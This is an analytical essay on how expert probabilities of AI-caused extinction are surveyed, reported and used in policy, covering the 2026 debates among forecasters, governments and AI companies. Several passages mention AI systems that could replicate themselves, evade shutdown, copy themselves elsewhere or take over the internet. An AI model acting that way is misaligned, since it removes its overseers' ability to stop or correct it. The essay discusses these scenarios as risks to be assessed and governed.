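In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's short summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe"), describes three kinds of reply. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said far too little is known to estimate it.

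Omni gives no median, which is reasonable with a group like this. It also gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether 5 or 25 people declined to estimate. The three professors make up 6% of the sample. They work in the same subject at the same university, so they may well have discussed the question with each other, and their answers probably contain less information than three similar answers from people who had never met.

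Suppose 15 of the 50 had declined to give an estimate, 14 had put the risk at 10% or more, and 21 had put it lower. The newspaper could report that 40% of those who gave an estimate put the risk at 10% or more, or that 28% of everyone it asked did. If all 15 who declined privately put the risk that high too, the share of everyone asked would be 58%.

Some experts say they don't know how likely an AI disaster is. Leaving them out of the results assumes that they would have answered like everyone else. Recording their answers as zero treats them as if they were sure that AI is safe, and recording them as 50% treats them as if they thought disaster was as likely as not. It is best to report them as a separate group. For example, a report on 50 experts might say that 14 gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, 21 gave a lower chance, and 15 thought there was no basis for an estimate. The third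 group would be larger than the first, which is a finding about the state of the subject.

The response rate doesn't distinguish between people's reasons for not taking part, however. Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who objected to ESPAI's framing, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions, according to Scientific American. Others may decline because they think the evidence doesn't allow an estimate of the risk, and some may never open the email.

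Very few refusals in a survey do not show that respondents thought the question could be answered. Nearly everyone who began ESPAI's 2023 questionnaire finished it, according to AI Impacts, but some may have typed a number only because the form had a box for one. An option for "nobody knows enough to say", with space for a reason, would help to identify them, though people with a rough but useful opinion might choose it to save effort. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the option to a random half of the sample.

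### The IPCC's two scales

The Nordic researchers who declined were distinguishing how probable an event is from how much anyone knows about it, which a percentage doesn't do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a formal way of reporting each. For probability, it uses a *likelihood* scale that gives ordinary words fixed meanings.

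| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

They use a second scale, from very low to very high, for *confidence* in a finding. To choose a level, the authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement between studies and experts as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high. When the evidence is thin or contradictory, the authors can report low confidence and give no probability.

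On these scales, a coin toss and a first-ever heart transplant could both be given a 50% chance of success, the first with very high confidence and the second with low confidence. An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would get a low confidence rating, since the evidence is indirect and the experts disagree widely. ESPAI's percentages have no confidence rating, so a 5% from someone who has studied the subject for years looks the same as a 5% from someone who has hardly thought about it.

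The likelihood words fit catastrophic risks less well because they describe only probability, not severity. ESPAI's 2023 median of 5% would count as "very unlikely", and the 2024 median of 10% is at the top of the same category. An author who called human extinction "very unlikely" would be using the scale correctly, but many readers would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

Readers also tend to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and write down the probability they thought was meant. In an experiment published in 2009, American volunteers took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%, and many did so even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. A larger study in 2014 found the same pattern in samples from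 24 countries, in 17 languages. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term in each sentence, people's interpretations came closer to the official meanings.

Readers who take "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10% would worry more about an improbable danger than the authors intended. Readers could also make the opposite mistake of ignoring any danger called unlikely, even if they overestimate its probability, because estimating a probability and deciding whether to worry are separate judgments. Printing the number beside the word helps only with the overestimate. "Low confidence" in an estimate of catastrophe risk means that the true risk could be much higher or much lower than the estimate, but readers may take it to mean that a catastrophe is unlikely.

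### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. It is the second full edition of a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, as do other outside reviewers, but the writers have the final say over the content. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives governments a stake in the result but also lets them soften the wording.

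Because AI changes faster than the climate, an annual report alone would describe systems that companies had already replaced. Bengio's team therefore also published two shorter updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in prose and gives no single probability of catastrophe. The 2025 edition says that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within the next several years, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition says that by 2030 AI progress could slow down or level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

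The report could have drawn on existing estimates. Its 2026 edition cites the paper on ESPAI's 2023 wave, a RAND study of extinction risk from AI and an academic argument that AI could soon disempower humanity. But a single official number would have to combine answers that are in some cases hundreds of times larger than others, using a rule that some of the contributors would reject. The number would also depend on what governments and companies do next, and the report is meant to inform those decisions. Journalists and campaigners would probably soon quote it without its conditions, as has happened with ESPAI's medians.

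This caution makes expert opinion harder to interpret and check. "Some experts" could mean 5% of them or 60%, so a minister who reads that some think a loss of control implausible and some think it likely may picture two camps of equal size. A list of possible futures can mislead in the same way, since readers may assume that all are about equally probable. Vague descriptions also can't be scored, because the writers will have mentioned the outcome whether AI progress levels off by 2030 or accelerates. Readers also can't tell by comparing two editions whether the share of worried experts has grown.

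Bengio's team could avoid most of this without endorsing a number. Contributors could give anonymous estimates for a few precisely defined events. The report could print how many estimates fell into each range and how many contributors declined and why, next to a statement that the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Someone would work out the median and quote it alone, but other readers could check it against the full set of answers, and the next edition could show how those answers had changed.

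## Can a disputed probability of catastrophe guide policy?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his estimate while policymakers in Washington and Sacramento were rushing to set new limits on AI. The same week, Axios wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Officials who believe both reports must decide how to use an estimate that nobody can verify.

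### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that officials should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic of such an estimate: past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

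Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form the *reference class*, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

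Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would ruin farming worldwide. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and no comparable theory exists for either. Every input to Carlsmith's six-step estimate is a judgement, even though the estimate is laid out like a deduction.

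That leaves judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no forecaster has a record on anything like human extinction from AI, and that scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The second overestimates only one event in a hundred, and on those events her Brier score is worse by an average of about 0.00003. Over all events the difference is 0.0000003, which chance can easily outweigh. By their calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

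Their conclusion that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration is too strong. Their two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration can also be detected by counting how many predicted events happen. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events should see about five happen. If none does, she is probably exaggerating, since accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result less than 1% of the time. But this test would show only how well she judges everyday rare events, and the XPT found almost no link between people's short-run accuracy and their long-run views.

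Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that stops companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the people who wanted those models, and they do not have to accept a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasts may be too high, such as the belief in AI's power that draws people into the field, but leave aside reasons why they may be too low. They defend this by placing the burden of proof on high estimates, since campaigners use those to justify restrictions.

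In September 2026 they republished the essay, with the same central argument, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that current estimates are "no more rigorous" than those of 2024, but that they are not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead. They also say that quantitative forecasts are good in general, and that Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. So they object only to using probabilities of AI existential risk to inform policy. They do not respond in the preface to the replies to the original essay.

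### The replies

One of those came from Molly Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that other policies suit "a range of possible estimates". She asks how much restrictions would increase the risk and which range they mean, which readers can't tell without numbers.

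Hickman also defends probabilities for events with no clear reference class, because people can track how the numbers change. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while the press published articles confidently saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The figures would have helped an official that winter, but they are a weak parallel for forecasts of human extinction from AI, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow news of Russian troops at the border, had many earlier wars to learn from, and found out within weeks whether they were right.

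In another of Hickman's examples, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The idea is sound, since the size of each change reflects how likely each person had thought the attack was. But the first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. A reader can find the mistake only because Hickman gave numbers. But if someone who works in forecasting can make a mistake with small probabilities, a busy official probably will too.

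A reader who commented on the original essay objected more simply that if forecasts are too unreliable to show that the danger is high, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions determines who has to argue first, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Grace accepts that her survey's answers are rough, but a minister who ignores them and leaves AI companies alone is still guessing that the risk is low enough to justify doing so.

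The legitimacy objection is harder to answer because it would hold even if the risk were high. But it applies to inaction as well as regulation. The state owes a reason to people barred from downloading a model and to people an unregulated model might kill, and it can't offer either group one that every reasonable person must accept. The objection is strongest against bans, which take a lot from identifiable people, and much weaker against measures such as a duty to report accidents.

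### One rule at three levels of risk

A doctoral researcher in risk assessment, commenting on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that the probability of doom matters only in relation to particular decisions, so the first step is to find the level of risk at which a decision would change.

Suppose a country of 50 million people considers making companies pass an outside safety test before they release their most powerful models. The rule would cost $20 billion over ten years and remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe in that time. The catastrophe would kill 5 million people. The government values preventing each death at $10 million, so it counts the loss as $50 trillion. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the rule,

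expected benefit = *p* × 0.1 × $50 trillion = *p* × $5 trillion.

The rule's benefit is $0.5 billion if the risk is 0.01%, $50 billion if it is 1%, and $500 billion if it is 10%. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.4%. Officials who put the risk at 1% and officials who put it at 10% can therefore adopt the rule without settling their disagreement, while those who put it at 0.01% should reject it. The table shows the result for the same rule at different costs.

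| Cost of the rule | Break-even risk | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 0.004% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| $20 billion | 0.4% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| $200 billion | 4% | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 20% | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. The two estimates do lead to the same decision on the $20 billion rule, but not on the $200 billion rule, whose break-even point lies between them.

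The result depends just as much on how well the rule works. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point for the $20 billion version rises to 4%. If the rule makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability can justify it, and the higher the risk, the more damage it does. People who disagree about a costly restriction may therefore make more progress by debating its effects than by debating whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

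An official who doesn't know which estimate to believe has to weigh them all, so an alarming estimate can decide the matter even if she is almost sure it is wrong. If she is 96% sure that the risk is 0.01% but gives a 4% chance to its being 10%, her overall probability is 0.41%, just enough to justify the $20 billion rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything a believer gives up. The problem gets worse if the government also counts the loss of future generations. If it therefore treats the catastrophe as a thousand times worse, the break-even risk falls to 1 in 250,000. All three estimates would then justify the rule, along with almost any other rule that had a slight chance of helping, so the forecast would hardly matter.

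The two authors accept expected-value calculations for biological risks, where they think the evidence is better. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their follow-up from autumn 2026, cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments still failed to prepare, so even a well-supported estimate may not move them to act. Officials may also interpret a probability differently from an analyst. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a risk at which even the $200 billion rule is easily worth its cost.

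### Acting without an agreed number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do well across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Better protection for hospitals and power grids, for example, would help against ordinary criminals as well as AI. oliviahelens's critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their programme as reducing uncertainty, building resilience, and avoiding drastic measures that would make things worse if AI turns out to be "normal technology", which Narayanan and Kapoor use to mean a technology about as important as the industrial revolution. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends tracing the actual pathways to disaster, and says the measures needed will probably be less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

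This approach has some support from people who expect far more of AI. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that the two camps substantially agree on near-term policy priorities, despite fundamental disagreement about the long term. But that agreement covers the period before anyone builds strong AGI, and it may disappear when the choices require greater sacrifices.

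Choosing a policy for a range of estimates also requires a forecast, because someone has to set the range. Suppose an official wants to minimize the most she could lose by making the wrong choice about the $20 billion rule. If she adopts it and the risk is 0.01%, she wastes $19.5 billion. If she rejects it and the risk is 10%, she gives up $480 billion, so she adopts it. But if 0.5% is the highest risk she takes seriously, rejecting the rule costs her at most $5 billion, and she should reject it. Her choice depends on whether 10% is believable, even though she never has to pick a probability. As the commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out, a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may also be far too weak when the risk is high.

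*Precaution* means acting against a grave and irreversible harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. It appeals to people who distrust probability estimates, but governments can't take precautions against everything. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments do little about alien invasions, for example. Justifying precautions against AI but not against aliens still requires some judgement of how likely each threat is.

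Ignorance alone is a poor reason for alarm. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines Ed, who knows little about supervolcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is roughly 700 times too high. A government that reasoned like Ed would take costly precautions against one improbable disaster after another. Precaution is also a reason both for and against a restriction that has dangers of its own, for instance if it delays tools that defend against cyberattacks. Officials then have to judge which danger is more likely.

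A government can also pass a rule that takes effect only when AI shows a specified ability. This suits people who disagree now but would respond to the same evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12%. If that estimate applied to the invented catastrophe, they would reject the $20 billion rule. But they expected to move to about 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and evade shutdown, and at 1% they should accept the rule. Both the sceptics and the worried participants could therefore support passing a law now that introduces the test after such a finding, though the worried participants would rather not wait.

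Finding good triggers is itself a research problem. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one method on the AI debate by asking experts to draw simplified networks of forecasting questions whose answers would be especially informative. A trigger also depends on a forecast that the ability will appear early enough before the harm to leave time to act. Suppose a legislature waits for the trigger and then takes 18 months to pass a law. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, one of METR's estimates, it will have grown 18-fold by the time the law passes. Writing the law in advance avoids this delay, but legislators then have to predict which level of ability will be dangerous and whether tests will detect it.

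Damage from AI could trigger policy instead. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. He notes that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. titotal's essay gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. Researchers have fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But the largest attacks in the data killed only thousands of people, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. There are far fewer AI incidents to fit a curve to, and they involve today's systems rather than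 the future ones that people fear.

### Forecasts that already assume regulation

A forecaster may give a low probability of catastrophe because she expects governments to prevent it. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% if governments don't regulate AI and 1% if they do, and is 95% sure that they will. Her overall forecast is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. If a minister cancels the regulation because the forecast is only 2%, the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 20%. Another commenter on Hanania's article made this point, calling it obviously invalid to argue against regulating AI on the grounds that forecasters aren't worried.

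The same problem arises with other risks. A second commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk of an impact would be near zero, but giving up on deflection because of that forecast would raise the risk.

Knowing why a forecaster expects humanity to survive helps in setting policy. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive before making rough estimates of the probability of doom. Two forecasters may both put that probability at 2%, one because she thinks AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity and the other because he expects governments to ban it in time. Only the first forecaster's reason supports leaving AI unregulated.

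Researchers can avoid much of this problem by asking for two estimates of the risk, one with a policy and one without. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology panel, for example, estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* adds that conditional forecasts let people set priorities without agreeing on the absolute level of risk. This works for choosing between two rules that cost the same, since the one that removes the larger share of the risk is better whatever the total, but deciding whether either rule is worth $20 billion still requires an estimate of the total risk.

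Even a pair of risk estimates, one with regulation and one without, can mislead. If governments tend to regulate only after frightening accidents, futures with strict rules will often be ones where AI has turned out to be dangerous. A forecaster who thinks regulation reduces risk could then still give a higher risk with regulation than without it. To avoid this, researchers should ask forecasters what would happen if the government adopted a particular rule on a particular date, with everything up to then unchanged.

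A question about the risk without regulation also needs to state how much safety work companies would do voluntarily. Otherwise, two forecasters may answer it with very different futures in mind. The commenter who raised the asteroid example argued that climate scientists can describe a future without climate policy fairly clearly, because companies have little reason of their own to cut emissions. But AI companies have a reason to make their systems controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

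## What happens when governments or companies dispute the findings?

Suppose engineers report that a dam has a 5% chance of failing this year. The owner can challenge their *evidence* by saying they misread a gauge, their *motives* by saying they want the repair contract, or their *authority* by saying they have no right to inspect his land. He can also ignore the findings and *withhold* endorsement or money by refusing to sign the report or pay for the next one.

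Only the challenge to the evidence bears directly on whether the dam is cracked. The engineers may want the contract and still be right about the crack. Some challenges also name a fault that other people can check, while others don't. An outsider can reread the gauge, but can do little to test a complaint that the engineers are troublemakers. In 2025 and 2026, American officials and executives used all four kinds of challenge against warnings about AI, often in combination.

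### From a resignation to a presidential reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought competition put the companies' safety work under too much pressure, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

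Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a weak claim about what developers think, because even someone who puts the risk at 1% can agree that AI "could" kill us all. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, estimated the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He considered today's chatbots a low risk but was worried about AI that improves itself.

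Hubinger did not show how he reached his estimate, which is far above the panel forecasts. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even though that event is less extreme than the one Hubinger predicted and has 14 more years to happen. The summary above the L.A. Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which made his estimate even more alarming by moving the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

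Other researchers backed the warning. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior staff at AI developers were generally more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Companies could test that with an anonymous survey, which would be useful because AI Impacts probably surveys too few of their staff. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

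The best-known supporter was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that he told the BBC on 9 September that a 10% risk within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

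If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Hinton can rule out 1%. He might reply that humans have never made anything smarter than themselves, so anyone who is 99% sure that doing so will go well needs a strong reason. But a person who reasoned this way about every unfamiliar danger would overestimate the risks, as Ed did when his figure for a Yellowstone eruption was 700 times too high. Hinton's support shows that a leading scientist takes the danger seriously, but it adds little evidence about its size.

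Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reporter.gr in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told his staff that week that the company was considering slowing down, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Unlike most warnings in this debate, his included a timeframe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, if nobody added the necessary safeguards, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

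### What the White House disputed

President Trump's first replies were about the danger itself. "It's going to be fine," he told a reporter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026). "We'll always have something to stop them." He cited no test for this claim, which challenges the evidence and can be checked because it depends on whether people could shut down an AI system that was trying to stay on. Coxon had argued that switching the system off might fail, since it could already have copied itself elsewhere. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had chosen almost the same question as one that would change their minds.

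Within days, Trump was attacking motives. The Straits Times' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that on 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) also covers these comments. He did not say who was conspiring or which finding was false, so nobody can check the claim.

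Trump's best argument was that the United States was about a year ahead of China and would be in "a very bad position" if it lost. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, told CBS that China would "race ahead" if America paused. If so, an American pause might leave the world in the same danger, with the United States less able to do anything about it.

This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but it doesn't conflict with Hubinger's estimate. Coxon himself said on NBC that without international coordination, the same race might continue with China. The dispute is therefore largely about whether China would agree to limits, and governments can learn something about that by asking China. When President Xi visited Washington later in September, the two countries announced talks on AI.

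The administration also acted more cautiously than its public statements suggest. In June, after Anthropic told officials about its Mythos model, Trump ordered a framework for overseeing the release of the most advanced systems. An anonymous senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the administration wanted faster development, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about the danger. The source's industry has a stake in the outcome, but the split would explain how a Pentagon official could dismiss Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" in the same year that the Pentagon warned of risks from an Anthropic model.

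### Huang, LeCun and the status of Hinton's number

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. In September he said that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* on the Chinese technology site DoNews. He added that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong.

Huang is right about how Hinton got the number. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton himself told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". The claim about Hinton's record is an exaggeration. In 2016 he did say that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. But he spent decades working on neural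 networks when most of his field thought they were a dead end, and modern AI is built on them.

Hinton answered in an interview with the Guardian in October that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Although he no longer claims the number is accurate, his comparison works only if 10% is roughly right, because people do get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance of overturning.

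In October he put the risk at 10% to 20% over the next few decades. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total would reach 19% after two decades and 27% after three. His two statements are compatible if most of the danger comes in the first decade, perhaps because people either learn to control advanced AI by then or don't. A forecaster would have to state that assumption, but someone using a number to convey seriousness might never notice that the statements need reconciling.

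Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has also dismissed these percentages as gut feelings. His more substantial objection is that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the self-improving systems that worry Hubinger will not come from the methods AI companies now use. Researchers can test parts of his claim as models improve. So far, AI has reached several milestones sooner than most forecasters expected, which counts against confident claims about what language models will never do but doesn't show that they will reach superintelligence.

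"I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," LeCun said in a remark quoted by TVW, because AI will stand between people and most of what they read. Even if he is right about this, he could be wrong about extinction. Some sceptics also argue that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether legislators, who have limited time, react the same way.

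The L.A. Times describes two further arguments from optimists. One is that even a very capable AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, which would give them a chance to stop it. Hinton answers that it could do enormous damage just by talking to people or designing viruses. Laboratory tests and studies of persuasion can provide some evidence about who is right. The other argument is that earlier predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, didn't happen because people fixed the problems. But programmers spent years repairing software before 2000 because others had warned them, so the example is a reason to heed warnings.

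### The United States and two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February without the backing of the United States, which had supported the first edition. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed the lack of US backing. The US government does not appear to have published a list of errors in the report or a detailed reason for withholding its support, so other scientists have no specific objections to check.

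The lack of US endorsement could not change the report's text, because its writers have the final say. It is more likely to reduce the report's influence in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The report concluded that today's deployed systems are not capable of taking control of humanity. That finding would have been a better reply to Coxon than talk of a conspiracy, and Washington could have quoted it with more authority if it had endorsed the report.

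The United States did give reasons for opposing the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly voted to create in 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, objected that the panel went far beyond the UN's "mandate and competence", and that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". The delegation also appealed to national sovereignty.

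This American objection challenges the panel's authority, and people can check it against the panel's mandate, which is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report imposes no requirements on governments. The objection is stronger against the global dialogue on AI governance that the 2025 resolution also set up, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. A government could reasonably worry that the panel's findings would become demands in the dialogue. That worry would justify keeping the two bodies well apart, but it has no bearing on the quality of the panel's science. The panel went ahead without American consent.

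A government can also pressure a company that publishes alarming results. By September 2026 the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and the administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump cited his government's treatment of Anthropic as proof that he was a sufficient guardrail. Whatever the reasons for these measures, a company that sees a competitor lose government business may publish less about what its own models can do.

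### Does Anthropic profit from fear?

The argument over Anthropic's motives had begun a year earlier, in October 2025, when Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay on optimism and "appropriate fear". Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was spreading fear as part of a sophisticated strategy of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to its own advantage. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that were hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of them, and that it preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, an Indonesian account of the exchange.

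Sacks's charge rests on sound economics. A safety audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome the audit if it drove the small one out of business. Anyone can test the charge against a proposed law by checking who has to pay. The California transparency law that Anthropic supported in 2025 reserves its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it would do little to drive out start-ups. Other bills may burden them more, and a start-up that grows past the California threshold will face the same costs as other large developers.

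Vice President Vance repeated the suspicion on 14 September 2026. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. He named no provision that would favour them. He could have pointed to coordinated slowing, which raises a concern that rules for individual companies don't. If all the leading companies agreed to develop new models more slowly, each could save billions on training without losing ground to the others. Competition authorities are normally suspicious of such agreements.

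*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, partly fits this suspicion because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. However, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI research, and putting governments in charge of those tools would make a private cartel harder to run. The statement says only that society "may need the option to buy time", though newspapers described it as a call for a slowdown.

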